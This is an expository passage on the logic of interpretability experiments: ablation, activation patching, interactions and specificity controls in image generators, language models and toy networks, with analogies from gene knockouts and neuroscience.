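Necessity and sufficiency are yes-or-no properties, so they need a cut-off. We count a picture as containing a hat if its score $Y \geq \theta$. Feature $a$ is **necessary** for the hat in a picture if removing $a$ lowers the score from at least $\theta$ to below $\theta$. It is **sufficient** in a hatless picture if adding $a$ raises the score to at least $\theta$. Both claims are about one picture, with its prompt, starting noise and the state of all its other features. To claim that a feature is necessary for hats in general, we have to count how often it is necessary across many pictures.

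### Three rules for a hat

The table gives three possible rules for the hat score. Under each rule, the score starts at 1, and the entries show how much it drops after a removal.

| Rule | Remove $a$ | Remove the other feature | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = \max(a, b)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $Y = a \cdot b$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $Y = a + c$, with $c = 0.6(1 - a)$ | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Under the first rule, either feature is sufficient for a hat and neither is necessary, so removing one at a time has no effect. Under the second rule, each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two losses add up to 2, which is more than the whole score. It therefore makes no sense to say that $a$ accounts for some percentage of the hat.

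The third rule contains a backup, $c$, which is 0 while $a$ is present and rises to 0.6 when $a$ is removed. The total effect of $a$ is therefore 0.4, although its direct effect is 1. Whether $a$ is necessary now depends on the cut-off $\theta$. Without $a$, the picture still counts as having a hat if $\theta$ is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter has to keep $c$ at 0 while removing $a$. This is simple in a network, because the experimenter can record $c$ in an unaltered run and write that value back during the run without $a$. Zebrafish researchers did something similar when they disabled *upf1*, which prevented related genes from responding to a mutation.

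For any two parts, the loss from removing both is the sum of the single losses plus an interaction:

$$L_{AB} = L_A + L_B + I_{AB}$$

The interaction is 1 under the first rule, −1 under the second and 0.6 under the third. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in which every group of two or more parts can have its own interaction. If three features could each produce the hat, much as several of yeast's membrane pumps may do the same job, the whole loss of the hat when all three are removed would come from their three-way interaction. Nobody can test every group, because the 64 features that Baker's method may pick for one object form about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ groups.

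The yeast formula for interactions has the opposite sign, and it assumes that when parts don't interact, growth rates multiply rather than losses add. By that standard, the second rule has no interaction. Halving either feature halves the score and halving both leaves a quarter, as multiplication predicts, whereas adding the two losses would predict a score of zero. So whether two parts interact depends partly on the scale of measurement, and a classifier's hat score has no natural scale.

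Interactions can be large in real networks. *Interpretability in the Wild* identified 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as the circuit that picks the right name to complete a sentence. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of these heads with ones from a prompt that repeats no name, and the model's preference for the right name fell by 4.75 units. Replacing the activations of the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Replacing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, less than replacing the 26 alone. The 118 heads help while the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it is not, which could not have been predicted from the heads' separate effects.

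### Taking a part out and putting it in

The experimenter can also add features. Adding $a$ to a picture that has neither feature produces a hat under the first rule and nothing under the second, the reverse of what removal does. The same asymmetry appears in activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a network into another. A researcher can copy from a run without a hat into a run with one and see whether the hat disappears, or copy in the other direction and see whether a hat appears.

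Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the results of these two methods differ by the interaction between the part and everything that bypasses it. They used each method to rank all the attention heads in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model, on the name task. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.15.

The gap narrows as the two inputs become more alike, and it vanishes if the later layers respond linearly to the change. On a grammar task whose two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. But using similar prompts can hide a part's role. In removal tests with a pair of prompts that differed only in where each name appeared, none of the circuit's four "induction" heads ranked in the top 26, although one had ranked second when the prompts were less alike. Induction heads help to detect a repeated name, and both prompts repeated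 one, so the heads had much the same activity in each and there was little to exchange.

### A swap measures a difference, an ablation a level

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, puts this into two formulas. Suppose that a network's output on input $x$ is a base value plus a contribution from each part:

$$s(x) = s_0(x) + \sum_i \beta_i\, \alpha_i(x)$$

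Here $\alpha_i(x)$ is the level of part $i$ on that input, and $\beta_i$ is how strongly the output responds to it. An experimenter now alters one part while the network works on input B. Swapping in that part's level from input A, or ablating the part, changes the output by

$$\text{swap: } \beta(\alpha_A - \alpha_B) \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta\,\alpha_B$$

Suppose A shows a man in a fedora, B shows a man in a bowler, the output is the hat score on an open-ended scale, and $\beta$ is 1. A hat feature has level 5.0 in the fedora picture and 4.8 in the bowler picture. The swap moves the score by 0.2 and the ablation moves it by 4.8, or 24 times as much. The score depends heavily on the feature, but the swap has little effect because the feature's level is nearly the same in both pictures. A researcher who had only done the swap might wrongly dismiss the feature.

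The formulas also show why the choice of ablation matters. Resample ablation is a swap with a random donor, while mean ablation is a swap with an average donor, so its result depends on which pictures are averaged. If the average level over hat pictures is 4.9, mean ablation moves the bowler's score by 0.1. If the average over all kinds of pictures is 0.5, it moves the score by 4.3.

A swap can also change the result when a removal does not. Suppose two features each have weight 1 and no base value, and a hat appears whenever the total is above zero. In picture A each feature has level 1, so the total is 2 and there is a hat. In picture B each has level −0.5, so the total is −1 and there is no hat. Swapping either feature from A into B raises B's total to 0.5, and a hat appears. Removing either feature from A leaves a total of 1, so the hat stays. Each feature is therefore sufficient for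 the hat, but neither is necessary. Khemais uses the same levels to prove that every single swap can flip a decision that no single ablation flips.

Khemais found this pattern in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The task was to look up a value in a short list of keys and values. One marker preceded the key itself, and another preceded a coded version that the network had to decode first. Exchanging the output of one block of neurons between the two formats flipped the network's reading in 85% of cases. Removing the same block's contribution in the weights still left 57% of answers correct.

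In another of these networks, Khemais ablated one attention head, and the network then decoded plain keys, which need no decoding, in 93% of cases. When Khemais also ablated the block of neurons in the same layer, the network used coded keys without decoding them in 97.7% of cases and handled plain keys correctly. The second experiment suggests that the head and the block do the decoding. From the first experiment alone, someone would probably conclude that the head suppresses decoding.

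The formulas assume that contributions add and that removing one part does not change the others. Khemais used 39 sets of ablations to test how well a model with these assumptions predicted the behaviour of edited networks. The predictions were worse when the ablated parts interacted more strongly, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 sets seemed to show a clear cut-off between safe and unsafe cases, but it did not hold once the other 25 were included. The formulas are therefore a good guide to what each experiment measures, but nobody can yet say in advance how far to trust them in a given network. Swaps carry the further risk of working by a route that the unaltered network does not use.

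### From mattering to doing

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a part's causal relevance from its causal role. A part is relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and the same loss of behaviour is usually compatible with several roles.

Silencing a brain region can have a different effect from destroying it, as in the case of a region involved in the zebra finch's song. The bird sings badly as soon as researchers silence the region, but if they destroy the region, the bird later recovers its song. We can infer from the silencing that the region is relevant to song, but not that it generates the song.

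Suppose that removing a feature makes a man's hat disappear from the picture. The feature might mark the top of a head, or it might pass on the word "hat" from the prompt. If it marks the top of a head, removing it should also disturb crowns and haircuts but leave a hat lying on a table. If it passes on the word, the hat on the table should disappear too, haircuts should be unaffected, and the removal should matter most in the early denoising steps, when the prompt has the most influence. Hu and colleagues recommend first naming the operation the feature performs, then deriving what its removal should change, when, and what should stay the same. Predictions about what stays the same are especially useful because a removal that only damages the picture is unlikely to satisfy them.

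Even a list of roles does not show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on the mouse's motor cortex, where neurons in both halves of the brain become active before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to its former course. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The comparison suggests that each half can sustain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

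### Several explanations can pass the same tests

Even a complete set of removals may not identify the mechanism. The rules $\max(a,b)$, $a + b - ab$ and $\min(1, a+b)$ give identical hat scores for every combination of present and absent features, so an experimenter who only switches features on and off could not tell them apart. Setting both features to half strength would distinguish the rules, since the scores would then be 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

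Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that passed their tests in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers found 85 circuits in it, meaning subsets of the network that still give every right answer when the rest is removed. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

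They also worked in the opposite direction, writing down two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each match with a kind of swap, in which they set an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked that the two outputs agreed. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways. Even a perfect score therefore did not show which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

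The problem grew with network size. As the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of readings, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

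These counts depend partly on how incompatibility is defined. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, a difference that doesn't matter for some purposes. Someone who only wants to take hats out of pictures can use any explanation that predicts the result of an edit. But success in one kind of test doesn't justify the stronger claim that "this is how the network draws a hat." Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out. Méloux and colleagues think a stricter standard might, such as one that also requires an explanation to justify leaving out the rest of the network. They accept that large models may behave differently from toy ones, but want to see the reason demonstrated.

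### Do knockouts without effect count against modularity?

Most of this reasoning assumes that when an experimenter removes one part, the rest of the system keeps working by the same rules. Philosophers of causation call this modularity. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* takes its definition from James Woodward, who describes a system by a set of equations, one for each effect. The system is modular if each equation holds over some range of changes to its inputs and one can override any equation without changing the others.

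The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argued in 2008 and 2009 that many biological systems fail this test, and used gene knockouts as evidence. Mitchell estimates that up to 30% of knockouts have little or no visible effect, though Boone cites other estimates of 10% to 15%. If a spare copy of the gene has taken over, Mitchell sees no great difficulty, since the experimenter can remove the copy as well. But sometimes the animal still looks normal after every copy is gone. Mitchell infers that the remaining genes may have begun to interact in new ways. Removing one gene would then have changed the equations for others, and the experiment would reveal little about what the gene normally does. Mitchell concludes that biology needs new ideas about causation and cannot rely on a uniform method of investigation.

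Boone replies first that an effect nobody has seen may still exist. Mice without the gene for the MC5-R receptor had seemed normal in appearance, growth, behaviour and hormone levels. Then researchers made them swim for three minutes in a stress test and noticed that they stayed wet longer than their littermates. A gland defect made their coats hold nearly twice as much water. The German Mouse Clinic, which examines mutant mice by standard procedures, studied more than 80 knockout lines in its first few years and found new traits in 95% of them. Researchers who had taken the lack of an effect as a sign of reorganization would have had less reason to keep looking.

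The second reply concerns cases where the organism does adapt. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first and then learns to walk on the remaining ones. Boone argues that the leg made its own separate contribution, so losing it impairs walking at once, and that feedback restores walking later. This adaptation is a consequence of the removal, so Boone thinks it leaves modularity intact.

The third hat rule has one equation for the backup, $c = 0.6(1-a)$, and one for the score, $Y = a + c$. Removing $a$ changes the value of $c$ but neither equation, so the system is modular even though it compensates. Mitchell's argument needs a change in an equation itself, such as a score that starts to count $c$ twice once $a$ is gone.

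Boone's best example is the Purkinje cell, a large neuron in the cerebellum whose bursts of firing depend on sodium currents. When researchers partly blocked the sodium current with a fast-acting toxin, the bursts continued because the opposing potassium currents fell by about half. Bursts also continued in mice without the gene for one type of sodium channel, but this time because the calcium current was larger and the potassium current had become less responsive to calcium. That last change looks like a new relationship between two currents, which is what Mitchell predicted. Boone replies that this change is also a downstream effect of the knockout, and concedes that a system may be modular only over short periods. This saves the principle, but it helps less with knockout mice, which have had their whole lives to adjust.

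An image generator with fixed weights is an easier case. Each part computes the same function of its inputs whatever the experimenter does elsewhere, so it can compensate only when its inputs change, as $c$ does. Mitchell's objection applies again if someone retrains the network after the removal, because training changes the functions themselves. Modularity in this sense does not imply that a network has separate parts for separate jobs, which is what biologists usually mean by the word.

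### Experiments on systems with known workings

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers can look up how this processor works, which nobody can do for a mouse or a large network. Jonas and Kording simulated every transistor and ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they disabled the 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each game.

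| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the total.) Some of the 186 transistors are each necessary for Donkey Kong to start, but it would be a mistake to name them "Donkey Kong transistors". Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding numbers, that happen to matter for one game's first frame.

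Jonas and Kording think the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game. Generating a picture of a man in a hat is more like running a game, because it requires shapes, shading, positions and much else. Measuring something narrower, such as the width of the brim, might better show what a feature does.

What a knockout can prove also depends on how the experimenter disables the part. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing it to stay on, so the rest of the chip received a wrong signal instead of none. Multiplying a feature by −60 may likewise send a wrong signal to the rest of the image generator.

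The second test system is a network that Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved to play Space Invaders. It has only 19 neurons and plays poorly, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. But its connections stay fixed, and the researchers could cut any of them. They removed each neuron in turn, then each connection.

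Removing neuron 0 together with all 11 of its connections made little difference to the score. Yet cutting one of those connections, a loop from neuron 0 back to itself, did more damage than any other single cut. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". One of the inputs excites it, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 becomes so active that the player freezes. If the experimenter also cuts the connection from that input, the player recovers. Neuroscientists call similar cases in animals, where a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first, the Sprague effect.

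Single lesions therefore gave a poor picture of the network, even though the researchers had tried every one. The lesions that lowered the score most also tended to disturb the correlations between neurons most. This agreement made the ranking look more reliable than it was, because both measures came from single lesions and so missed any effects that appear only when parts are removed together.

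Fakhar and Hilgetag's alternative was to remove parts in many combinations and calculate each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. Imagine adding the $N$ parts to an empty network one by one, in every possible order. The Shapley value of part $i$ is its average contribution at the moment it joins:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big]$$

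where $S$ is the set of parts that came before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the score the network gets with only those parts working. There are far too many orders to try, so the researchers sampled 1,000. Neuron 0 now came first among the neurons, and its loop had a high value. The input connection that excites it, which had seemed unimportant when cut alone, had a large negative value.

Shapley values also can't distinguish two spare copies from two parts that are useless without each other. Under the rule $\max(a,b)$, whichever feature joins first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a value of 0.5. Under $a \cdot b$, the second to join contributes 1, so each value is again 0.5. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also calculated interactions between pairs of connections. The strongest was between the loop and the input connection, so they knew to examine that pair.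 They learned why it mattered by recording the neurons during play and seeing "do nothing" prevail over the other actions.

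## Removing one feature or group of features from an image generator

Fakhar and Hilgetag could cut every connection in their game-playing network because it had only 19 neurons. An image generator can have hundreds of millions of weights, so experimenters have to pick a small set of parts to remove. How they pick those parts affects what they can prove by removing them.

### Objects in a GAN

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, studied GANs that each drew one kind of scene, such as churches, bedrooms or conference rooms. The layers they examined have 512 units, and each unit produces a coarse map with one number for each location in the picture. The researchers enlarged a unit's map to the size of the picture and kept the locations above a threshold. They then compared this area with the areas that a separate network, trained to segment images, had labelled as table, tree,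 window and so on. Their measure of agreement was intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{unit's area} \cap \text{object's area}|}{|\text{unit's area} \cup \text{object's area}|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 units matched tables or parts of tables.

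Such a match is only a correlation. To look for causes, Bau and colleagues forced units off (to zero) or on (to a fixed value typical of the object) and measured how much of the picture the object then covered. Their average causal effect is the object's area with the units forced on minus its area with them forced off. This number combines gain and loss of function, so a large effect could come mostly from either. Because objects usually depended on several units, the researchers used optimisation to search for the set with the largest effect.

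In images of conference rooms, removing the 20 units chosen for people erased most of the people. Curtains and windows were just as easy to erase. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. In some kinds of scene, a similar-looking object, such as a painting, replaced the window.

Bau and colleagues suggest that the GAN has learned which objects are optional. A conference room has to have chairs, and building codes require bedrooms to have windows. It may also be that more than 20 units can produce chairs, so enough of them remained after the removal. Both explanations predict smaller, sparser chairs.

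Activating units had equally uneven effects. The researchers chose single locations in pictures of churches and set 20 door units there to their average value for doors. A door appeared if the location was on a building, especially where there was already a window or brickwork, and its size, orientation and material suited the building. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The units are therefore sufficient to produce a door only in some surroundings, and other parts of the network determine much of how the door looks.

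*GAN Dissection* also includes an early specificity control. The researchers looked at the images that activated each unit most and found 20 units whose images had obvious flaws. Removing these units improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the new images more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time when the selected units were removed and 49.9% of the time, about chance, when random units were removed.

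The random units were an imperfect control, however. The test used pictures in which the flawed units were highly active, and the random units may have been nearly inactive in those pictures, in which case removing them could not have changed much. A stricter control would use random units that were as active as the flawed units in the same pictures.

### Tracing a concept to individual weights

Nguyen and colleagues removed individual weights from the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.4. Let $m_i$ be 1 if weight $i$ is intact and 0 if the experimenter has set it to zero, and let $J$ measure how strongly the model draws a concept. Their method, component attribution, assumes that

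$$J(m) \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i\, m_i$$

Each weight makes a fixed contribution $\alpha_i$, whatever happens to the others. One could estimate the contributions by removing many random sets of weights and fitting a regression. Earlier researchers needed 100,000 such trials to explain one prediction of an image classifier. A diffusion model would be slower still, because it needs many denoising steps to make each picture. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimate the contributions from the slope of $J$:

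$$\alpha_i \approx w_i\, \frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivative is the rate at which $J$ rises as the weight rises, and removing the weight changes it from $w_i$ to zero, so multiplying the derivative by $w_i$ estimates how much $J$ falls. If a weight is 0.5 and $J$ rises by 2 for each unit of weight, the estimated fall is 1. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the estimate for every weight. Weights with a positive score help produce the concept, and weights with a negative score suppress it.

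To check the approximation, the researchers removed small random sets of weights 1,000 times, and the predicted changes in $J$ correlated well with the real ones. But the method then removes the weights with the most extreme scores, for which the slope may predict the change in $J$ less accurately.

A slope-based score can also miss redundancy. Under the hat rule $Y = a + b - ab$, either feature alone produces a full hat. When both are present, the slope is $1 - b = 0$ with respect to $a$ and $1 - a = 0$ with respect to $b$. Both features therefore score zero, although removing both removes the hat.

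To find the positive components for "church", Nguyen and colleagues defined $J$ as the difference between the noise the model predicts for that word and the noise it predicts for an empty prompt. They set to zero the top 0.1% of weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each location in the picture separately. Then they generated 500 pictures for each of ten classes and used the image classifier ResNet50 to identify what was in them.

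| Class removed | Recognised before | Recognised after | Other classes before | Other classes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 76.2% | 1.6% | 78.4% | 73.5% |
| English springer | 93.8% | 1.4% | 76.4% | 71.9% |
| French horn | 98.6% | 4.4% | 75.9% | 70.9% |
| Garbage truck | 85.6% | 3.8% | 77.4% | 63.7% |
| Cassette player | 7.2% | 0.4% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Average of all ten classes | 78.2% | 1.8% | 78.2% | 71.2% |

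General damage cannot explain these results, because it would have made the other classes nearly as hard to recognise as the target. But the removals do affect the other classes, by about 5 percentage points for the church and 14 for the garbage truck. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a concept is mostly localised in a small number of weights, some of which also serve other concepts. The cassette player adds little evidence, because the model could hardly draw one before the removal.

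The result depends heavily on where in the network the weights are. The researchers repeated the experiment in other kinds of layer, with these averages over the ten classes:

| Location of the removed weights | Target class recognised | Other classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers | 1.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-attention | 5.3% | 58.0% |
| Cross-attention | 25.4% | 42.3% |
| Residual connections | 19.0% | 20.9% |

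Removing features in the residual connections is hardly specific. When the target was the church, ResNet50 afterwards recognised only 3.8% of churches, but also only 10.2% of everything else.

Removing negative components had the opposite effect. For this experiment, $J$ measured how well the model denoised five real photographs of the target. After the removal, ResNet50 recognised 93.8% of generated churches, up from 76.2%, and 27.6% of generated cassette players, up from 7.2%. Recognition of the other classes fell by about 4 points in each case. Some weights in the intact model therefore work against the concept named in the prompt, much like the "dog" feature in FLUX that suppresses cats.

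### Why amplifying a part is a poor substitute for removing it

If negative components suppress a concept, strengthening them should make it disappear. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by multiplying the negative weights by 1.5, 2 or 3. They compared the results with those from removing the positive weights, again averaging over the ten classes.

| Intervention | Target class recognised | Other classes recognised |
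|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| Negative weights × 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Negative weights × 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| Negative weights × 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| Positive weights set to zero | 1.6% | 70.4% |

Amplification has no natural stopping point, as removal does at zero, so an experimenter's conclusion can depend on the factor chosen. Someone who tried only a factor of 1.5 would conclude that the negative weights do nothing. Someone who tried only 2 would call them specific suppressors, and someone who tried only 3 might think that much of the model depends on them.

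The linear model does not help to choose the amount either. It predicts that multiplying a weight by $s$ changes $J$ by $(s-1)\,\alpha_i$, so a factor of 1.5 should have half the effect of a factor of 2. In the pictures, a factor of 1.5 had no measurable effect. $J$ may not be linear in $s$, or it may be linear and the classifier may still recognise the object until $J$ falls below some level.

Amplifying a feature also tests something different from removing one. If strengthening a suppressor keeps a church out of the image, the weights that draw churches may still be intact, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore reveals little about those weights.

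### Removing tokens and parts of cross-attention

An experimenter can also change the text that enters the generator. *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Conceptor, which replaces a word such as "painter" with a weighted sum of up to 50 other tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's vocabulary. It learns the weights from 100 of the model's own pictures of the concept. To explain a single picture, Conceptor removes one token from the sum and generates the picture again from the same starting noise. If the new picture is more than 95% similar to the old one, according to the image-comparison model CLIP, the token stays out. Conceptor repeats this until no remaining token can be removed without changing the picture by more than that threshold allows.

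For one picture of a painter at work, the remaining tokens included "Monet", although the prompt did not mention him. Removing that token made the painting in the picture disappear. A picture of a snake depended on "twisted" and "gecko".

Conceptor handles redundancy better than an experiment that puts each part back before removing the next, because the tokens it discards stay out. If "Monet" and "Impressionism" could each supply the painting, Conceptor would discard whichever it tested first and keep the other in the explanation.

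A more basic problem is that the tokens explain only a substitute for the word, their weighted sum. Pictures made from this sum had an average CLIP similarity of 86.2 to the originals, well below the 95 that Conceptor requires before it treats two pictures as the same. Chefer and colleagues also found that a token's effect depends on the other tokens, so one cannot work out what it contributes to a picture from what it produces alone. Alone, "link" produces a video game character of that name, but as part of "bridge" it adds a solid span between the two sides.

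Bae, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Dissection of Cross-Attention Subspaces in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed parts of the machinery that carries text into the picture. In each cross-attention head, a fixed matrix converts text vectors into image features. They split this matrix into components by singular value decomposition:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each component detects one direction $u_i$ in the text vectors and writes one direction $v_i$ into the image features, with strength $\sigma_i$. To find the components for Van Gogh's style, the researchers compared the averaged text vectors of two prompts, such as "a mountain" and "a mountain in Van Gogh style". A component's score is the size of the difference in its response:

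$$\big|\,\sigma_i \left( \langle c_{\text{style}}, u_i \rangle - \langle c_{\text{plain}}, u_i \rangle \right)\big|$$

This is better than ranking components by how active they are, because it measures what each component would contribute to the image features, though not what later layers do with that contribution.

Setting the top 15–20% of components to zero removed the concept from the picture, but removing more than 30% could damage the whole picture. Bae and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the concept's components. Those for neon light produced glowing outlines, and those for Van Gogh produced brushwork without a scene. The components for nudity produced whole human figures, which suggests that they represent more than nudity. Removing them sometimes produced a clothed person and sometimes a scene with no person in it.

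In a larger test, the researchers removed the top 20% of nudity components and used prompts designed to produce nude pictures. The share of pictures in which a detector found nudity fell from 25.0% to 4.2% on one set of prompts and from 97.9% to 41.1% on a harder one. They did not report removing a random 20% for comparison. Removing 30% can be enough to damage the picture, so it is unclear how much of the decrease comes from weakening the prompt in general.

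### Removing channels that respond to an illusion

A grey patch looks lighter on a dark background than on a light one. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, asked whether diffusion models respond to such illusions internally, and whether the response affects the images the models generate. They gave their main model, which generates images of churches, 35 colour illusions, each with two regions of the same colour that look different to people. In one middle layer, 140 of the 512 channels (which Bau and colleagues call units) responded differently to the two regions, by at least half a standard deviation.

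The researchers added a little noise to each illusion and set the 140 channels to zero while the model removed the noise. They measured how much the difference in brightness between the two regions changed. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the difference between the illusion and a version of it on a plain white background. The average change was 0.011. Removing three random sets of 140 channels gave −0.001, 0.006 and 0.017, so removing the illusion-sensitive channels had about the same effect as removing random ones. Strengthening the illusion-sensitive channels up to threefold had no consistent effect either.

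Yet removing the same channels did have an effect inside the network. It reduced the next layer's response to the illusion by 43.8%, compared with an average of 4.7% for 500 random sets of channels. The 43.8% figure is too high because the researchers used the same 35 pictures to choose the channels and to test them. When they chose the channels on 34 pictures and tested them on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%. When they split the pictures into five groups instead, it was 8.7%.

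Ranka and Chopra call these responses "perceptual phantoms" because they affect later processing but not the picture. Similarly, knocking out a gene can alter the activity of other genes without visibly changing the animal. If the interpretation is right, a feature can respond reliably to something in a picture, and other features can depend on that feature, even though it doesn't help draw the thing it responds to.

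This conclusion calls for caution. The two regions are the same colour, and the model's task was to restore the original picture, so a good restoration would make them the same colour however the network responded to the illusion. The model also started from a picture with little noise, so most of the original was already visible. Removing the 140 channels changed the restored picture by only 4.6% of the error already present in the restoration, and removing random channels had a similarly small effect. The experiment may mainly show that the model hardly needs this layer for an easy task.

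The evidence on how removing channels affects the whole picture is mixed. With little noise, removing the 140 channels disturbed the picture 18–21% more than removing random channels. One layer further on, removing illusion-sensitive channels disturbed it 9–14% less. Ranka and Chopra emphasise the second result as a sign that the response fades on its way to the output.

They also copied activations from the illusions into the model while it restored the plain versions, and again saw no change in the pixels. For the variant with a single denoising step, they added a large brightness signal to one region's activations as a positive control, an intervention that should change the pixels if the test can detect anything. It did not change them either, so the single-step test can't distinguish a phantom from a feature that affects the image.

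### Pushing the network into abnormal states

When removing features changes the picture, the main alternative explanation is that the intervention put the network into a state it never normally enters, which is also the usual worry about zero ablation. This could explain why tripling the negative weights ruined unrelated classes and why removing 30% of cross-attention components spoiled whole pictures.

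Researchers can test for abnormal states directly. Ranka and Chopra compared the activations they had copied from the illusions with those the plain versions normally produce. The average cosine similarity was 0.58, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and they regard about 0.9 as normal. Adjusting the copied activations to match the mean and variance of the normal ones did not change the outcome.

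An abnormal state could also hide a real effect if later layers correct it. Ranka and Chopra propose this for DiT-XL/2, a diffusion model with 28 blocks in sequence. Activations they copied into the second-to-last block caused a large disturbance in the last block, which they say then absorbed it. But replacing the activations in the last six blocks also left the picture almost unchanged, even though no later block could have corrected the change. It seems more likely that the test was insensitive.

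For edits to a concept embedding, one can define the normal range by its results. Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, call a text input $c$ valid if nearly all the pictures it produces look natural:

$$P(\text{picture is natural} \mid c) \geq 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small tolerated share of failures. An edit that stays within this set has not simply broken the generator. The definition covers only the input and the output, though, and a natural-looking picture could still come from unusual activations in between.

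Varying the size of the removal helps test whether a concept disappears because the network is breaking down, in which case other concepts should deteriorate at the same time. When Nguyen and colleagues removed more and more weights, recognition of the other classes dropped only after recognition of the target had almost reached zero. Up to that point, the removal was fairly specific, so abnormal states are a poor explanation for the results.

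### Controls for specificity

A removal experiment should be compared with removing the same number of random parts, but matching the number may not be enough. Component attribution multiplies each weight by a slope, so it tends to select large weights. Most weights in a random 0.1% would be smaller, and removing them would do less damage for that reason alone. A fair control would therefore remove random weights of similar magnitude, just as a control for GAN units would remove units with similar activity. Nguyen and colleagues used random removals to check their formula but did not report a random control for the pictures. The loss of the church is still convincing, because the same edit spared most other classes. A random control would show how much of the 5-point spillover comes from losing any 0.1% of the weights.

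| Experiment | What was removed | Random removal of equal size | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | 20 of 512 units | For flawed units | Segmentation network for objects; FID and people for flaws |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.1% of weights | Not for pictures | ResNet50 |
| Bae and colleagues | Top 20% of cross-attention components | None reported | Nudity detector |
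| Ranka and Chopra | 140 of 512 channels | Yes | Brightness of the pixels |

Removing a feature also calls for a check on **image quality**. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components for nudity, a detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 798 to 43. On 30,000 ordinary captions, FID improved slightly, from 14.1 to 12.4, and the match between picture and caption barely changed. Bae and colleagues measured only the match with captions, which can miss visual damage because a distorted picture of a dog still matches the word "dog".

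The experimenter should also test whether the model can still draw **untouched concepts**, and similar concepts make the hardest test. A model that can no longer draw garbage trucks may still draw a French horn but fail to draw a fire engine. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing Rembrandt's style could affect Caravaggio's, and that the cross-attention components for Van Gogh overlapped with those for Monet.

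He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, combine the intended change and the side effects in one number, the editing precision ratio:

$$\text{EPR} = \frac{\text{average change in the target attribute}}{\text{average change in the other attributes}}$$

Classifiers score each attribute before and after an edit, and the formula uses the size of each change but not its direction. He and colleagues applied it to strengthening SAE features in pictures of faces, but it would work equally well for removal. Changing one feature for "smiling" gave an average ratio of 4.47 over 32 pictures. For "big nose" the ratio was 1.06, so the nose changed hardly more than the average unrelated attribute.

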